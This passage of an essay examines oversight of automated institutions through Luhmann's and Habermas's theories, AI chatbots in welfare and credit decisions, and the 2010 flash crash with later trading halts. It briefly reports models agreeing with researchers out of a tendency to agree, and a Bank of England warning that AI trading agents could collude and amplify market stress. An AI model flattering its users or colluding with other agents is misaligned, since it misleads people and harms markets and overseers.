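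Luhmann's theory rules out a check on behalf of society as a whole. Palmieri explains that Luhmann recognised only separate public spheres, such as the market for the economy and public opinion for politics. Palmieri doubts that public opinion gives politics much useful feedback, because elections are years apart, fresh news displaces old news, and politicians pay more attention to polls of voting intentions than to what people think about an issue. In the delay model's terms, voters correct a government slowly and based on its most recent acts. Palmieri supports this doubt mostly by reasoning, with little measurement. Palmieri suggests that plenary sessions and official gazettes show more of what happens in politics between elections.

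The theory has room for conflict because a refusal is as much a communication as an agreement. Luhmann expected solidarity to form inside society, in movements that define themselves against others and do not want a truce. Baraldi and colleagues added protest to the English edition of their glossary because the concept had become more important. A campaign against a scoring formula could affect several subsystems at once. A boycott would cost the firm money, a lawsuit would require a court to rule, and a demonstration would make politicians worry about votes. The campaigners could get the formula changed without representing society in Luhmann's sense. Habermas, whose dispute with Luhmann became public in 1971, thought a democracy needs more than this.

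### Communication with machines that do not think

Luhmann separated minds from communication more sharply than most sociologists do. In his theory, people think, but their thoughts never enter a conversation directly. We can therefore ask whether a machine takes part in communication without first settling whether it thinks. Elena Esposito, a former student of Luhmann's, took up this question in 2017 with the concept of artificial communication.

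*From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) explains the concept through double contingency, in which each of two parties acts on what it expects the other to expect. People cannot see into each other's minds, and communication develops as a way of coping with this uncertainty. A language model experiences no such uncertainty. Its replies still surprise the user because its makers programmed it to be unpredictable and it reworks choices that other people made in the texts it learned from. Esposito calls this virtual double contingency. The model works somewhat like a mirror that shows people their own society from an unfamiliar angle.

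Someone who argues with a welfare agency's chatbot may feel heard, and that could produce the kind of acceptance Luhmann described in 1969. The exchange amounts to oversight only if the argument reaches a person or triggers a rule that can change the decision.

Systems theorists disagree about whether language models are closed systems. Reichel, in 2011, described technology as a self-producing system with the code work/fail. In 2024, Watson and Romic treated ChatGPT as a subsystem of technology, and Lovasz argued more cautiously that advanced technology approaches a kind of autonomy. Zönnchen and colleagues, who review these three accounts, think they all use autopoiesis, or self-production, more as a metaphor than as a strict concept. In Luhmann's theory, a system can make sense of things only if it can apply the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations,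 which he called re-entry. A court does this when it asks whether a dispute is a legal matter at all.

Zönnchen and colleagues accept that a model's computations are closed in the limited sense that the model only computes, while minds think and society communicates. But they doubt that it is capable of re-entry. They argue that when a model writes "Is this step correct?" while working on a problem, it does so because those words are a likely continuation. They would see the beginnings of reflection in a model that questioned its own output and changed its processing in response, but they offer no test to distinguish this from text that only sounds reflective. It is hard to say what observation would settle either this question or the question of closure.

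Their comparison with older software matters more for oversight. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program in a formal language, so an unexpected result is a malfunction, and anyone with the rules can check the result. A neural network derives its computations from data that contain patterns no developer put there. An auditor who reads 299 of its decisions has no written rule to compare them with, so people first have to deliberate about what a correct decision would be.

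Explaining such a system also takes more than handing over information, because in Luhmann's theory information never passes from one system to another. Each recipient constructs it from what it already knows. Keenan and Sokol conclude that a single fixed explanation will fail many recipients, and that people should be able to question whatever does the explaining. Recipients should be able to accept or reject what they hear with enough confidence, even if they don't understand it perfectly. But Keenan and Sokol warn that explanations added to a finished model may look plausible and still be wrong, so that confidence can be misplaced. CK would have gained nothing from discussing a score that did not match the bureau's decision.

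### Organisations that respond to each other's programs

*When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* examines organisations whose software reacts to other organisations' software, rather than a person facing a machine. In Luhmann's theory, an organisation consists of decisions that build on earlier ones, and programmes set in advance which decisions are possible. If computers run those programmes, dealings between organisations become what the article calls programme–programme communication.

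The article illustrates this with an exchange between ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 about *Unhandled Love*, a poem by Daniel Bezerra written in the programming language C++. The poem defines "love" as an empty category and throws it as an error that nothing catches, so the program crashes. Both models identified this, and both at first interpreted the poem as about emotion. The researchers then passed each model's replies to the other, and the models settled into opposing roles rather than converging. Gemini's replies defended feeling and the human touch, while ChatGPT's insisted on structure and held that the program "is incapable of survival".

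This is an illustration and proves little about language models in general. The researchers chose which replies to pass on, introduced Luhmann's concepts into the conversation and did not repeat the exchange under controlled conditions. The article acknowledges these limits and adds that the models may have agreed with the researchers' interpretation simply because models tend to agree.

It is also doubtful whether Luhmann would have called such an exchange communication if nobody had been reading it. In his 1997 article, he argued that every act of communication presupposes conscious minds in its environment. On that view, two programs that exchanged scores overnight would not be communicating, even if they settled who could have a phone. Under the looser condition in the 2026 article, programs may be communicating if later outputs select from earlier ones, form stable expectations and lead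 to further selections. This condition fits more easily with other writers' claim, made in 2025 and 2026, that institutions will stop needing people. Esposito is more moderate. Zönnchen and colleagues report that she expects human roles to remain indispensable, though communication may no longer have to give them priority.

The article's most useful example for oversight is a credit-scoring program that many other organisations anticipate and adapt to. The article argues that no single operation need determine the outcome, so asking whether a human remains in the loop is not enough. If an operator refuses applicants with low scores, and the credit bureau lowers the score of anyone an operator has refused, one early mistake can produce a series of refusals, much like the chain of exclusions that Luhmann described. A reviewer at the operator would confirm that the refusal followed from the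 score, and a reviewer at the bureau would confirm that the score followed from the refusals, so both could do their jobs properly and leave the mistake in place. To find and correct it, somebody would need access to both firms' files and the power to change both programs.

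## 1971 to 1992: Habermas's reply and the role of law

Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher and social theorist in the Frankfurt School tradition, spent two decades answering Luhmann. Bohman's *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* describes Habermas's lasting goal as a theory of democracy based on rational consensus. If Luhmann was right, there would be no place in society where such a consensus could take effect.

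Habermas and Luhmann made their dispute public in 1971 in a joint book on whether systems research offers a theory of society or a social technology. Habermas charged Luhmann with turning questions about what is right into questions about what keeps a system running. He argued that if we judge a norm only by whether it works, we cannot tell a justified order from one that people merely put up with, and administrators gain a reason to keep that question out of public debate. Luhmann replied that a discussion is a system too. Only one person can speak at a time, the participants have to settle on a topic, and time runs out. So even a discussion free of domination leaves out most of what matters, and Luhmann thought it far too narrow a mechanism for coordinating a complex society.

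Both criticisms apply to institutions that use AI. An agency that judges its software by how few claimants complain is doing what Habermas feared. A citizens' panel that spends three weekends on one formula while the agency changes ten others has reached the limit Luhmann described.

### What Habermas conceded

Baxter (2002), in *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law*, finds that the encounter with Luhmann left Habermas much more sympathetic to systems theory, while Luhmann seems to have been unaffected. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas accepted that a society has to keep its economy and administration working as well as hold its members together through shared norms. He argued that economic trouble tends to become trouble for the administration because governments now try to manage the business cycle. But in his view a malfunction becomes a crisis only when people feel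 it threatens their social identity, and a description of the system alone cannot show when that happens.

*The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) conceded much more. Habermas described the economy and the state administration as systems that run largely without agreement. He contrasted them with the lifeworld, the shared background of meanings, norms and abilities that people rely on, mostly without noticing, when they talk to one another. In the lifeworld, people coordinate by making claims that others can accept or reject for reasons. This is also how they pass on a culture, hold groups together and bring up children.

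As tradition settles fewer questions, people have to argue about more of them and are more likely to disagree. Money and administrative power reduce the need to argue. Habermas called them steering media because they coordinate action without anyone having to be convinced. A shopper and a shopkeeper need to agree only on the price, and a driver can obey a parking rule just to avoid the fine.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had listed influence and commitment to values as two further media. Habermas rejected them because both still depend on reasons. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without asking for an explanation, for example, trusts that the doctor could give one.

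Power fits the concept less well than money does. Nobody can measure it precisely or save it up, and a command puts one party above the other. Habermas therefore held that power needs a justification beyond its legal form, and that the people subject to it must be able to dispute whether its goals are really shared. Baxter doubts that power belongs in the same category as money. The poor fit is useful for oversight because it means an administration can never entirely avoid giving reasons.

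Habermas linked the two systems to the lifeworld through four roles:

| Role | What people give | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Labour | Wages |
| Consumer | Demand | Goods and services |
| Client of the state | Taxes | Public services |
| Citizen | Mass loyalty | Political decisions |

Each exchange turns something particular into something general. An employer buys a person's skills as hours of labour, and a government receives citizens' opinions as support or lack of support. Habermas did not think this was harmful in itself.

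### Colonisation

The harm begins when money or power replaces agreement in areas of life that depend on agreement, such as families, schools and public debate. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, and his main example was the welfare state. He counted the legal right to income that protects people who cannot work as historical progress. But the office that pays them has to fit each claimant's situation into its categories. In 1981 he was already describing "centralized and computerized handling of social exigencies by large, distant organizations". He argued that such treatment affects how claimants see themselves and makes communities less willing to help. A bureaucracy also contradicts its own purpose when it prescribes therapy to make people self-reliant.

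Habermas supported the thesis with research on German welfare, school and family law, which Baxter considers dated. The thesis also offers no way to weigh the harm it identifies against the benefit. A claimant may well prefer a rigid computer that pays on time to a neighbour's charity or a local official's moods. The more specific danger is that claimants lose the chance to say that the categories don't fit their situation, and one can check for that in any agency.

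The philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated the book into English, objected in the mid-1980s that Habermas had conceded too much. He argued that people in offices interpret rules, bargain over them and ask colleagues for reasons. In his view, defining an administration as a system without norms rules out making it more democratic from the inside before anyone has tried. Baxter agrees on the facts and calls it "plainly false" that such organisations can do without the lifeworld. Habermas himself had admitted that they could not reach their goals if their members stopped communicating informally.

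Automation weakens this objection, though. An agency with 500 caseworkers has 500 people who might notice that a rule is producing absurd results and tell a supervisor. If software replaces most of them, much of the informal talk McCarthy had in mind would disappear. Habermas's 1981 description of offices was exaggerated, but it may fit an automated agency better than it fit the offices of his day.

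### How public debate becomes binding

Habermas next turned to law to show how reasons could get from the lifeworld into the systems. *Law and Morality* (Habermas, 1986) begins with the sociologist Max Weber's view that people accept modern law because of its form. Its rules are general and systematically ordered, and courts and officials apply them by strict procedures. On that view, a program that applied the same published rule to everyone would need little further justification.

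Habermas answered that predictability is one value among several. It can conflict with a fair distribution of opportunities, for example, and choosing between them is a moral question. History also provided evidence against Weber, because the nineteenth-century states that came closest to his model seemed legitimate mainly to the classes that benefited most, as the workers' movement showed. Habermas concluded that legality creates legitimacy only if legal procedures leave room for moral argument.

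*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) turned this into a standard for legislation. A legal rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In the foreword to Denver University Law Review's *Fifth Annual Legal Theory Symposium* (1999), Nancy Ehrenreich describes the approach as proceduralist, because the legitimacy of a law depends on how people make it and not on what it contains. Habermas also set out how a real society might come near the standard:

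1. People run into a problem in daily life and discuss it in voluntary associations, which Habermas called civil society. Customers whom phone operators have refused might compare their letters and find that they all recently moved house.
2. Campaigns and the press carry the problem to a wider public, which forms an opinion. Habermas counted a poll as public opinion only if a focused debate had come before it.
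3. Elections and parliamentary debate turn that opinion into law. Parliament might forbid credit bureaus to penalise people for moving.
4. The law binds administration and markets in terms they can process. Citizens may follow it because they find it justified, while a credit bureau may follow it only because of the fine.

Habermas called law a "transformer" because of this double character. It turns demands that people state in ordinary language into a form that affects even those who don't care about the reasons for them.

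He did not expect every decision to take this route. He thought it unavoidable that parliaments, courts and ministries mostly follow routines, but he cared whether outsiders could interrupt those routines when a conflict arose. He pointed to the antinuclear, environmental and feminist movements, which began in civil society and gained official attention only after a long period of debate. He also listed obstacles, including large inequalities of power, concentrated control of the media and parties that manage public opinion. Gerstenberg, in *Radical democracy and the rule of law*, quotes his conclusion that "the rule of law cannot be had without radical democracy" and thinks it essentially correct.

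The model allows different bodies to share the work. Sanchez-Mazas, in *A Systemic Theory of Democracy*, reports the political theorist Mark Warren's view that Habermas was describing a whole system of democracy. Later work on "deliberative systems" also spreads the tasks over many places. In oversight, a newspaper can find out what an institution did, a court can judge it and a parliament can change the rule, though each handover adds to the response delay.

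Scholars disagree about whether the 1992 book moved towards Luhmann or away from him. Baxter argues that it quietly broke with the theory of 1981, in which only money and power could pass between lifeworld and system. In the 1992 book, public opinion also acts on parliament through influence, which Habermas had earlier refused to count as a steering medium. Baxter welcomes the change, but thinks Habermas should borrow from Luhmann to explain what a system is. Kjaer (2006), in *Systems in Context*, sees the two theories converging until Luhmann's had absorbed almost all of Habermas's. Habermas and Luhmann did come to share much of their vocabulary, but they continued to disagree about whether a good reason can change what an institution does.

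### The link that automation strains most

Software puts the most strain on the fourth step, where law binds administration and markets. Suppose a law allows phone operators to refuse only applicants who are "unlikely to pay". Human clerks can argue about what that means, but a program needs a numerical limit on the estimated risk of default. Among 100,000 applicants, a limit of 20% might exclude 8,000 people, and a limit of 15% might exclude 14,000. The choice between these limits would then determine whether 6,000 people get a phone, even though parliament never discussed it and an engineer may have made it quickly.

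Part of this problem predates the software. Habermas noted in 1986 that welfare states pass laws with broad goals and open-ended clauses, which bind judges and officials less tightly. Officials filled in the details case by case, and the people affected could sometimes argue with them, whereas a program fills in the details for everyone in advance.

Software can also tie decisions more closely to what parliament chooses. If the limit is a single number in the program, parliament can set it, and every decision follows the new limit the next day. This is harder with a model that has learned thousands of weights from past data, because no single weight corresponds to "unlikely to pay". Lawmakers can still state which results they will accept and have someone test whether the model produces them.

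The first step also becomes harder, because people who each receive a separate refusal on a screen may never learn that they share a problem. AI tools for group discussion, such as the Habermas Machine, mainly help with the second step, forming a common opinion, but they would not reveal how the engineer had translated the law.

### Luhmann's answer

*Quod Omnes Tangit* (Luhmann, 1996), a reply to the 1992 book, takes its title from the medieval maxim that what concerns everyone requires everyone's agreement. The maxim came from Roman law on wards with several guardians. One guardian could approve ordinary transactions, because any other rule would have damaged business. But one guardian could not end the guardianship of all the others, and relations among the guardians required the agreement of all. A similar division of labour seems sensible for automated institutions, with wide agreement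 on the rules and authority to decide single cases quickly.

Luhmann's main complaint concerned time. Harste (2020), in *Law and Morality*, quotes him objecting that in Habermas's theory "time stands still". Courts are busy and have to decide soon, with whatever information they have. But for Habermas, a rule's validity depends on whether everyone affected could agree to it ("could" is the last word of Luhmann's article), and nobody can hold that discussion.

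The complaint is partly unfair. In a passage of the 1986 lectures that Harste also quotes, Habermas valued legal procedures for producing binding decisions "in due time", and he did not expect judges to wait for a consensus. But the complaint applies more strongly to software than it did to courts. A parliament can debate a credit law for a year. If the bureau retrains its model every week, the model will change about fifty times in that year, and asking whether everyone could have agreed to each version gives an overseer little guidance.

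In Luhmann's account, legal arguments make it look as if reasons justified a decision, when in fact the need to decide produced the reasons. Habermas objected that on this view "there are no good arguments for why bad arguments are bad".

The disagreement suggests a test for automated explanations. Suppose a bureau tells an applicant it refused her because of an unpaid bill, and she proves she paid it. If her score changes, the reason played a part in the decision. If her score stays the same and the bureau sends a different explanation, it gave the first reason only to calm her.

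In 1992 Habermas still credited systems theory with "keen observations of how the democratic process is hollowed out". But he objected that if subsystems can only observe one another, nobody can explain how politics coordinates them. Harste remarks that Luhmann and his followers could very well be right about this, in which case the lack of an explanation would be a fact about society rather than a fault in the theory.

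### Negotiation and reflexive law

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave Luhmann a different answer in 1989. He argued that it is ministries, firms and unions that act, not subsystems, and that the people in them understand law, money and politics well enough to negotiate across the boundaries between subsystems. For example, a phone company's lawyer and finance director can agree with a ministry official on a rule that all three can work with.

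This is a strong reply to the claim that subsystems cannot reach one another. It supports Habermas less, because a bargain among organisations may ignore everyone who takes no part in it, including the customers the operator refuses. It also depends on people who understand several subsystems at once, and no such person need be involved when a bureau's program sends a score to an operator's program.

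In 1983 Gunther Teubner, a legal scholar who drew on both Luhmann and Habermas, proposed a middle position he called reflexive law. Law cannot dictate results inside another subsystem, but it can require that subsystem to build procedures for correcting itself. In many countries, for example, labour law leaves most wages to employers and unions but settles who may bargain and by what rules. Teubner later warned that a law that demands more, ignoring how a field works, may have no effect, damage the field, or overload the legal system with details it cannot handle.

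Suppose a credit bureau issues 10,000 refusals a month. A reflexive statute would require the bureau to set up a complaints panel that includes consumers, to record the panel's reasons, and to revise its formula whenever the panel upholds more than 20% of a month's complaints, without specifying who deserves credit. In March the panel hears 400 complaints and upholds 100, or 25%, so the bureau has to investigate. Its engineers discover that the formula treats a recent change of address as a sign of default. They remove that factor, so the statute has led to the correction of a fault that parliament did not know about.

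One objection is that the panel is not independent, because the bureau pays it and can influence what counts as an error. If the bureau tells the panel to uphold only mistakes in arithmetic, the panel might uphold 20 of 400 complaints, or 5%. That would be too few to trigger the duty to revise the formula, so the address factor would stay.

A regulator could expose this by drawing 300 refusals at random, including those of people who never complained, and having independent reviewers decide them again. If the reviewers find 24 wrong, the error rate is about 8%, which suggests roughly 800 wrong refusals a month, compared with the 20 the panel found. But the regulator would then need its own standard for a correct refusal, and reflexive law was supposed to leave that kind of judgement to the bureau. Teubner's approach needs this outside check, and is compatible with it if the regulator uses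 the sample only to test whether the panel finds errors and leaves the bureau to repair the formula.

### Observations that would favour each position

Luhmann and Habermas both expect firms to respond to fines, so firms' obedience to a new law would not show which of them is right. They disagree about whether the reasons behind the law still matter once the fine is in place.

Evidence would favour Luhmann if institutions responded only to their own concerns, such as costs or votes. Firms would then react the same way to a given fine whether it followed a long public debate or a decree. They would follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by withdrawing the cheapest contract instead of reviewing refusals, and return to their old practice when inspections stopped.

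Habermas's position would gain support from cases in which a complaint from the people affected by a program led to its correction for the reasons they gave. The correction would also have to cover people who had never complained, last after the press lost interest, and come early enough to prevent or repair most of the harm. If public debate corrected each faulty program only after the agency had replaced it, that would support Luhmann's point about time.

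Comparing institutions that face the same outside rules but have different internal procedures would test Teubner's position. The position would gain support if institutions with stronger complaints panels corrected more of their faults, as measured by random samples that outsiders draw and judge. If the panels reported fewer errors each year while outsiders found as many as before in their samples, the objection about institutions judging their own work would be right.

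## 2006 to 2026: high-frequency markets and the automatic trading halt

Stock and futures exchanges were among the first institutions where software made decisions faster than people could follow. By 2010 high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did a large share of the trading in US markets. Nobody reviewed each trade. Exchanges relied on automatic trading halts, and a crash on 6 May 2010 showed that even a very short halt could have a large effect.

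### 6 May 2010, second by second

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on CME Group's exchange in Chicago. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices had been falling that day on bad news about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio.

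The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 30,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 2,700 in the next. But volume is a poor guide to demand, because it also rises when traders are rushing to sell. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts on an earlier occasion, when it traded partly by hand and took price into account.

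High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. But they rarely hold large positions for long, and by 2:41 they were selling too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume that the fund company's program used to set its pace.

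The price fell fastest in the last half-second. Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, testified that it dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, when several traders sold a total of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond.

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The pause had given buyers time to arrive, though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

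The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis was under way. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each stop was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. A few well-known shares sold for one cent, while others sold for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

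That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60% or more away from their level at 2:40. More than 20,000 trades qualified. The exchanges chose this threshold after the event, and a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price still stood.

### The inquiry and CME's objection

The pause lasted five seconds. The regulators published their findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, which is about 2.5 million times as long as the pause. They had released a preliminary report after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). But no human overseer could have met the delay condition when the price was falling by 1% in half a second. The pause could work at that speed because it required only a measurement of the price, not an explanation for it.

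On 1 October CME Group objected to the findings' emphasis on one seller, a fund company. The company's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. It accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME regarded the orders as legitimate hedging in a market that was already falling for other reasons.

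CME's figures are compatible with the staff's timeline, in which the program ran for several minutes after the pause. CME and the staff disagree about what the seller's small share of the volume proves. If much of the remaining volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to each other, a seller with 5% of the total may still have supplied most of the contracts that someone had to keep. CME also had an interest in the answer, because the sale took place on its exchange. Its point about the last half-second is harder to dismiss, since several traders made those sales.

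Daly took almost the opposite view in *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column. He blamed one badly timed order, which "could have happened to anyone", and saw no systemic fault. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he allegedly placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash, planning to cancel them. Outside researchers have had trouble settling the matter because they cannot see the trading programs' instructions.

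CME attributes the recovery to the pause. A single event cannot prove this, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the claim is plausible, since prices recovered after the pause while the large seller was still active, and it does not depend on which account of what caused the fall in prices is right.

### Crashes that end before anyone notices

Many crashes are over before a person could see them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes shorter than 1.5 seconds. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8%, and a spike when it ticked up at least ten times in a row and gained more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten for every trading day. One crash took 25 milliseconds,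 whereas a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

The sizes of the events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which larger moves become rarer at a steady rate. The sizes stopped fitting this pattern when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a switch from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", in which programs alone set prices.

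Their model explains why such a phase would be unstable. Each of N traders watches the last m price movements and picks a strategy. The number of different strategies is 2^(m+1), and the important quantity is the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

A program that has to act within milliseconds can consult only a little history, so m is small. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, so about six of 100 traders would share each one, and many would buy or sell at the same moment. The ratio of strategies to traders, η, is then 0.16. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, η is about 10, and traders rarely use the same one. In the crowded market, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, N, so four times as many traders produce swings four times as large, compared with about twice as large in the uncrowded market. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders whose strategies run against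 the popular ones.

They had no data on who made the trades, so they inferred from the timing alone that people were not involved. They also invited other explanations. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer one in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, using almost the same definition of an event and data on 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years.

The 2014 sample contained 526 events and the 2021 sample 1,461, nearly three times as many. But 444 of the 2021 events, or 30%, occurred in American Airlines stock on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who have bet against a stock rush to buy it back. Without them, 2021 still has 1,017 events, nearly twice as many as 2014. Only 81 of the stocks were in both samples, so the choice of companies may account for part of the difference.

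Henrichs and colleagues attribute most of these events to thin liquidity, meaning few standing orders to buy or sell near the current price. The largest jumps tended to occur when trading volume was low, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Most events came shortly after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders. When buy orders near the current price are cancelled, the next order to sell is filled at a lower price. Both people and machines can cancel orders, and the pattern was similar in 2007 and 2008, when people still did more of the trading.

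This weakens the claim that removing people creates a different kind of market, but does not settle the matter, because Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full record of orders and do not rule out other causes. One explanation calls for more variety among programs, the other for more standing orders at vulnerable times of day. Under either explanation, the event ends before anyone can intervene. It is usually clear within 50 to 100 further trades whether the price will recover.

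### What regulators built

The SEC approved its first new safeguard in June 2010, more than three months before its staff finished explaining the crash. The safeguard, a pilot described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades at extreme prices.

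The new rule compares each share with its own average price over the preceding five minutes, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. For a large company the band is normally 5% either way. If the share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. Other thresholds stop the whole market:

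| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| A large company's share reaches 5% above or below its five-minute average | No trades outside the band, then a five-minute pause if the price is stuck for 15 seconds |
| Most other shares reach 10% above or below it (wider for very cheap shares) | The same |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | The same |
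| The S&P 500 falls 20% | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

On 6 May 2010, a market-wide trading halt required a fall of 10%, which the market did not quite reach. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest, enough to stop trading under the present rule, which has a 7% threshold.

CME still uses very short pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a current version, meant to let traders change their orders so that proper prices can return. Outside US trading hours, trading also pauses for two minutes if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

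Other safeguards apply to the trading firm. Since the SEC's Market Access Rule of November 2010, brokers have had to run automatic checks for obvious errors and breaches of credit limits before sending orders to an exchange. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls among the main improvements of the period.

Automatic trading halts did not prevent the brokerage Knight Capital from losing over $460 million on 1 August 2012, when a faulty program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Staff had time to act but could not tell which part of the software was at fault, and their first attempt at a repair made the problem worse. A kill function, which cancels all of a firm's open orders at once, would have let them stop first and look for the cause afterwards. The European Union has required trading firms to have one since 2018.

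Regulators also wanted to shorten the next inquiry. In 2010 the SEC had no single record of orders across US stock exchanges, and its staff had to piece one together. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that follows every order from start to finish. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Daly had thought in 2010 that the audit trail and the circuit breakers left regulators little more to do.

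### When halts multiplied

A halt helps if traders can use the time to work out what a security is worth. On the morning of 24 August 2015, as fears about China's economy drove markets down, the safeguards made securities harder to value.

The trouble centred on exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other securities. Suppose the basket is worth $100 and the fund's share falls to $95. A trader can buy the fund, sell the basket and gain $5. Such trades pull the two prices back together, but they require a reliable price for the basket. That morning, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the securities in the funds' baskets from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders could not price the funds, fund prices dropped, and exchanges halted trading 1,278 times.

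A halt did not solve the problem, because a fund could reopen while part of its basket was still closed and immediately be halted again. The price bands could also delay the recovery. They were based on a fund's recent average price, so a fund that had dropped from $100 to $70 might hit its upper limit on the way back to the correct price. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC found opening procedures and trading rules had made the situation worse.

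Late openings in New York cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly. The main fault was a rule that treated each security separately, even though a fund's value depends on all the securities it holds. Each safeguard worked as its designers intended, but nobody had tested how the safeguards would work together on a turbulent morning.

China had a similar experience a few months later. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading across the market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and ended it for the day after a fall of 7%. The market crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January. One explanation is that traders who see a halt approaching sell quickly to avoid being locked in, which brings the halt closer. The authorities suspended the rule within four days of introducing it, which shows how fast people can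 change a rule when everyone can see that it has failed.

The US market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered them four times. The MWCB Working Group, which the US exchanges set up to study market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. But the exchanges were judging rules they had helped to write, and no one can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

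### Slowing the market itself

A halt interrupts a market that otherwise runs continuously. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed ending continuous trading.

On most exchanges, a computer handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so being first by a millionth of a second can be worth money. When the E-mini rises, for example, a fund that follows the same index is briefly too cheap, and the fastest trader buys it from somebody who has not yet updated an offer. Budish and colleagues found that as traders spent heavily on speed, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. The people who post standing offers bear the cost, and they protect themselves by posting smaller offers at worse prices. If Henrichs and colleagues are right about thin liquidity,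 these smaller offers also make sudden crashes more likely.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then carries out all the matching ones at a single price where supply meets demand. Suppose one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. The head start helps only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, because otherwise both get their orders into the same auction. The chance of that is

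0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.1%

In the other 99.9% of cases, the better price wins.

This would change what the market rewards, which people can debate and decide once. It would not stop a fund company from selling at any price, or bring back human review. An exchange would hold 36,000 auctions an hour, and six would pass before the chess grandmaster noticed anything wrong. Longer intervals would give people more time but leave investors exposed for longer while they waited to trade. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have a reason to prefer the current system. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long used auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

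### Trading agents and the kill switch

The programs of 2010 followed fixed instructions. The Bank of England is now preparing for AI agents that devise and carry out trading strategies themselves, and its view of them has changed quickly. Commons reported in October 2025 that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

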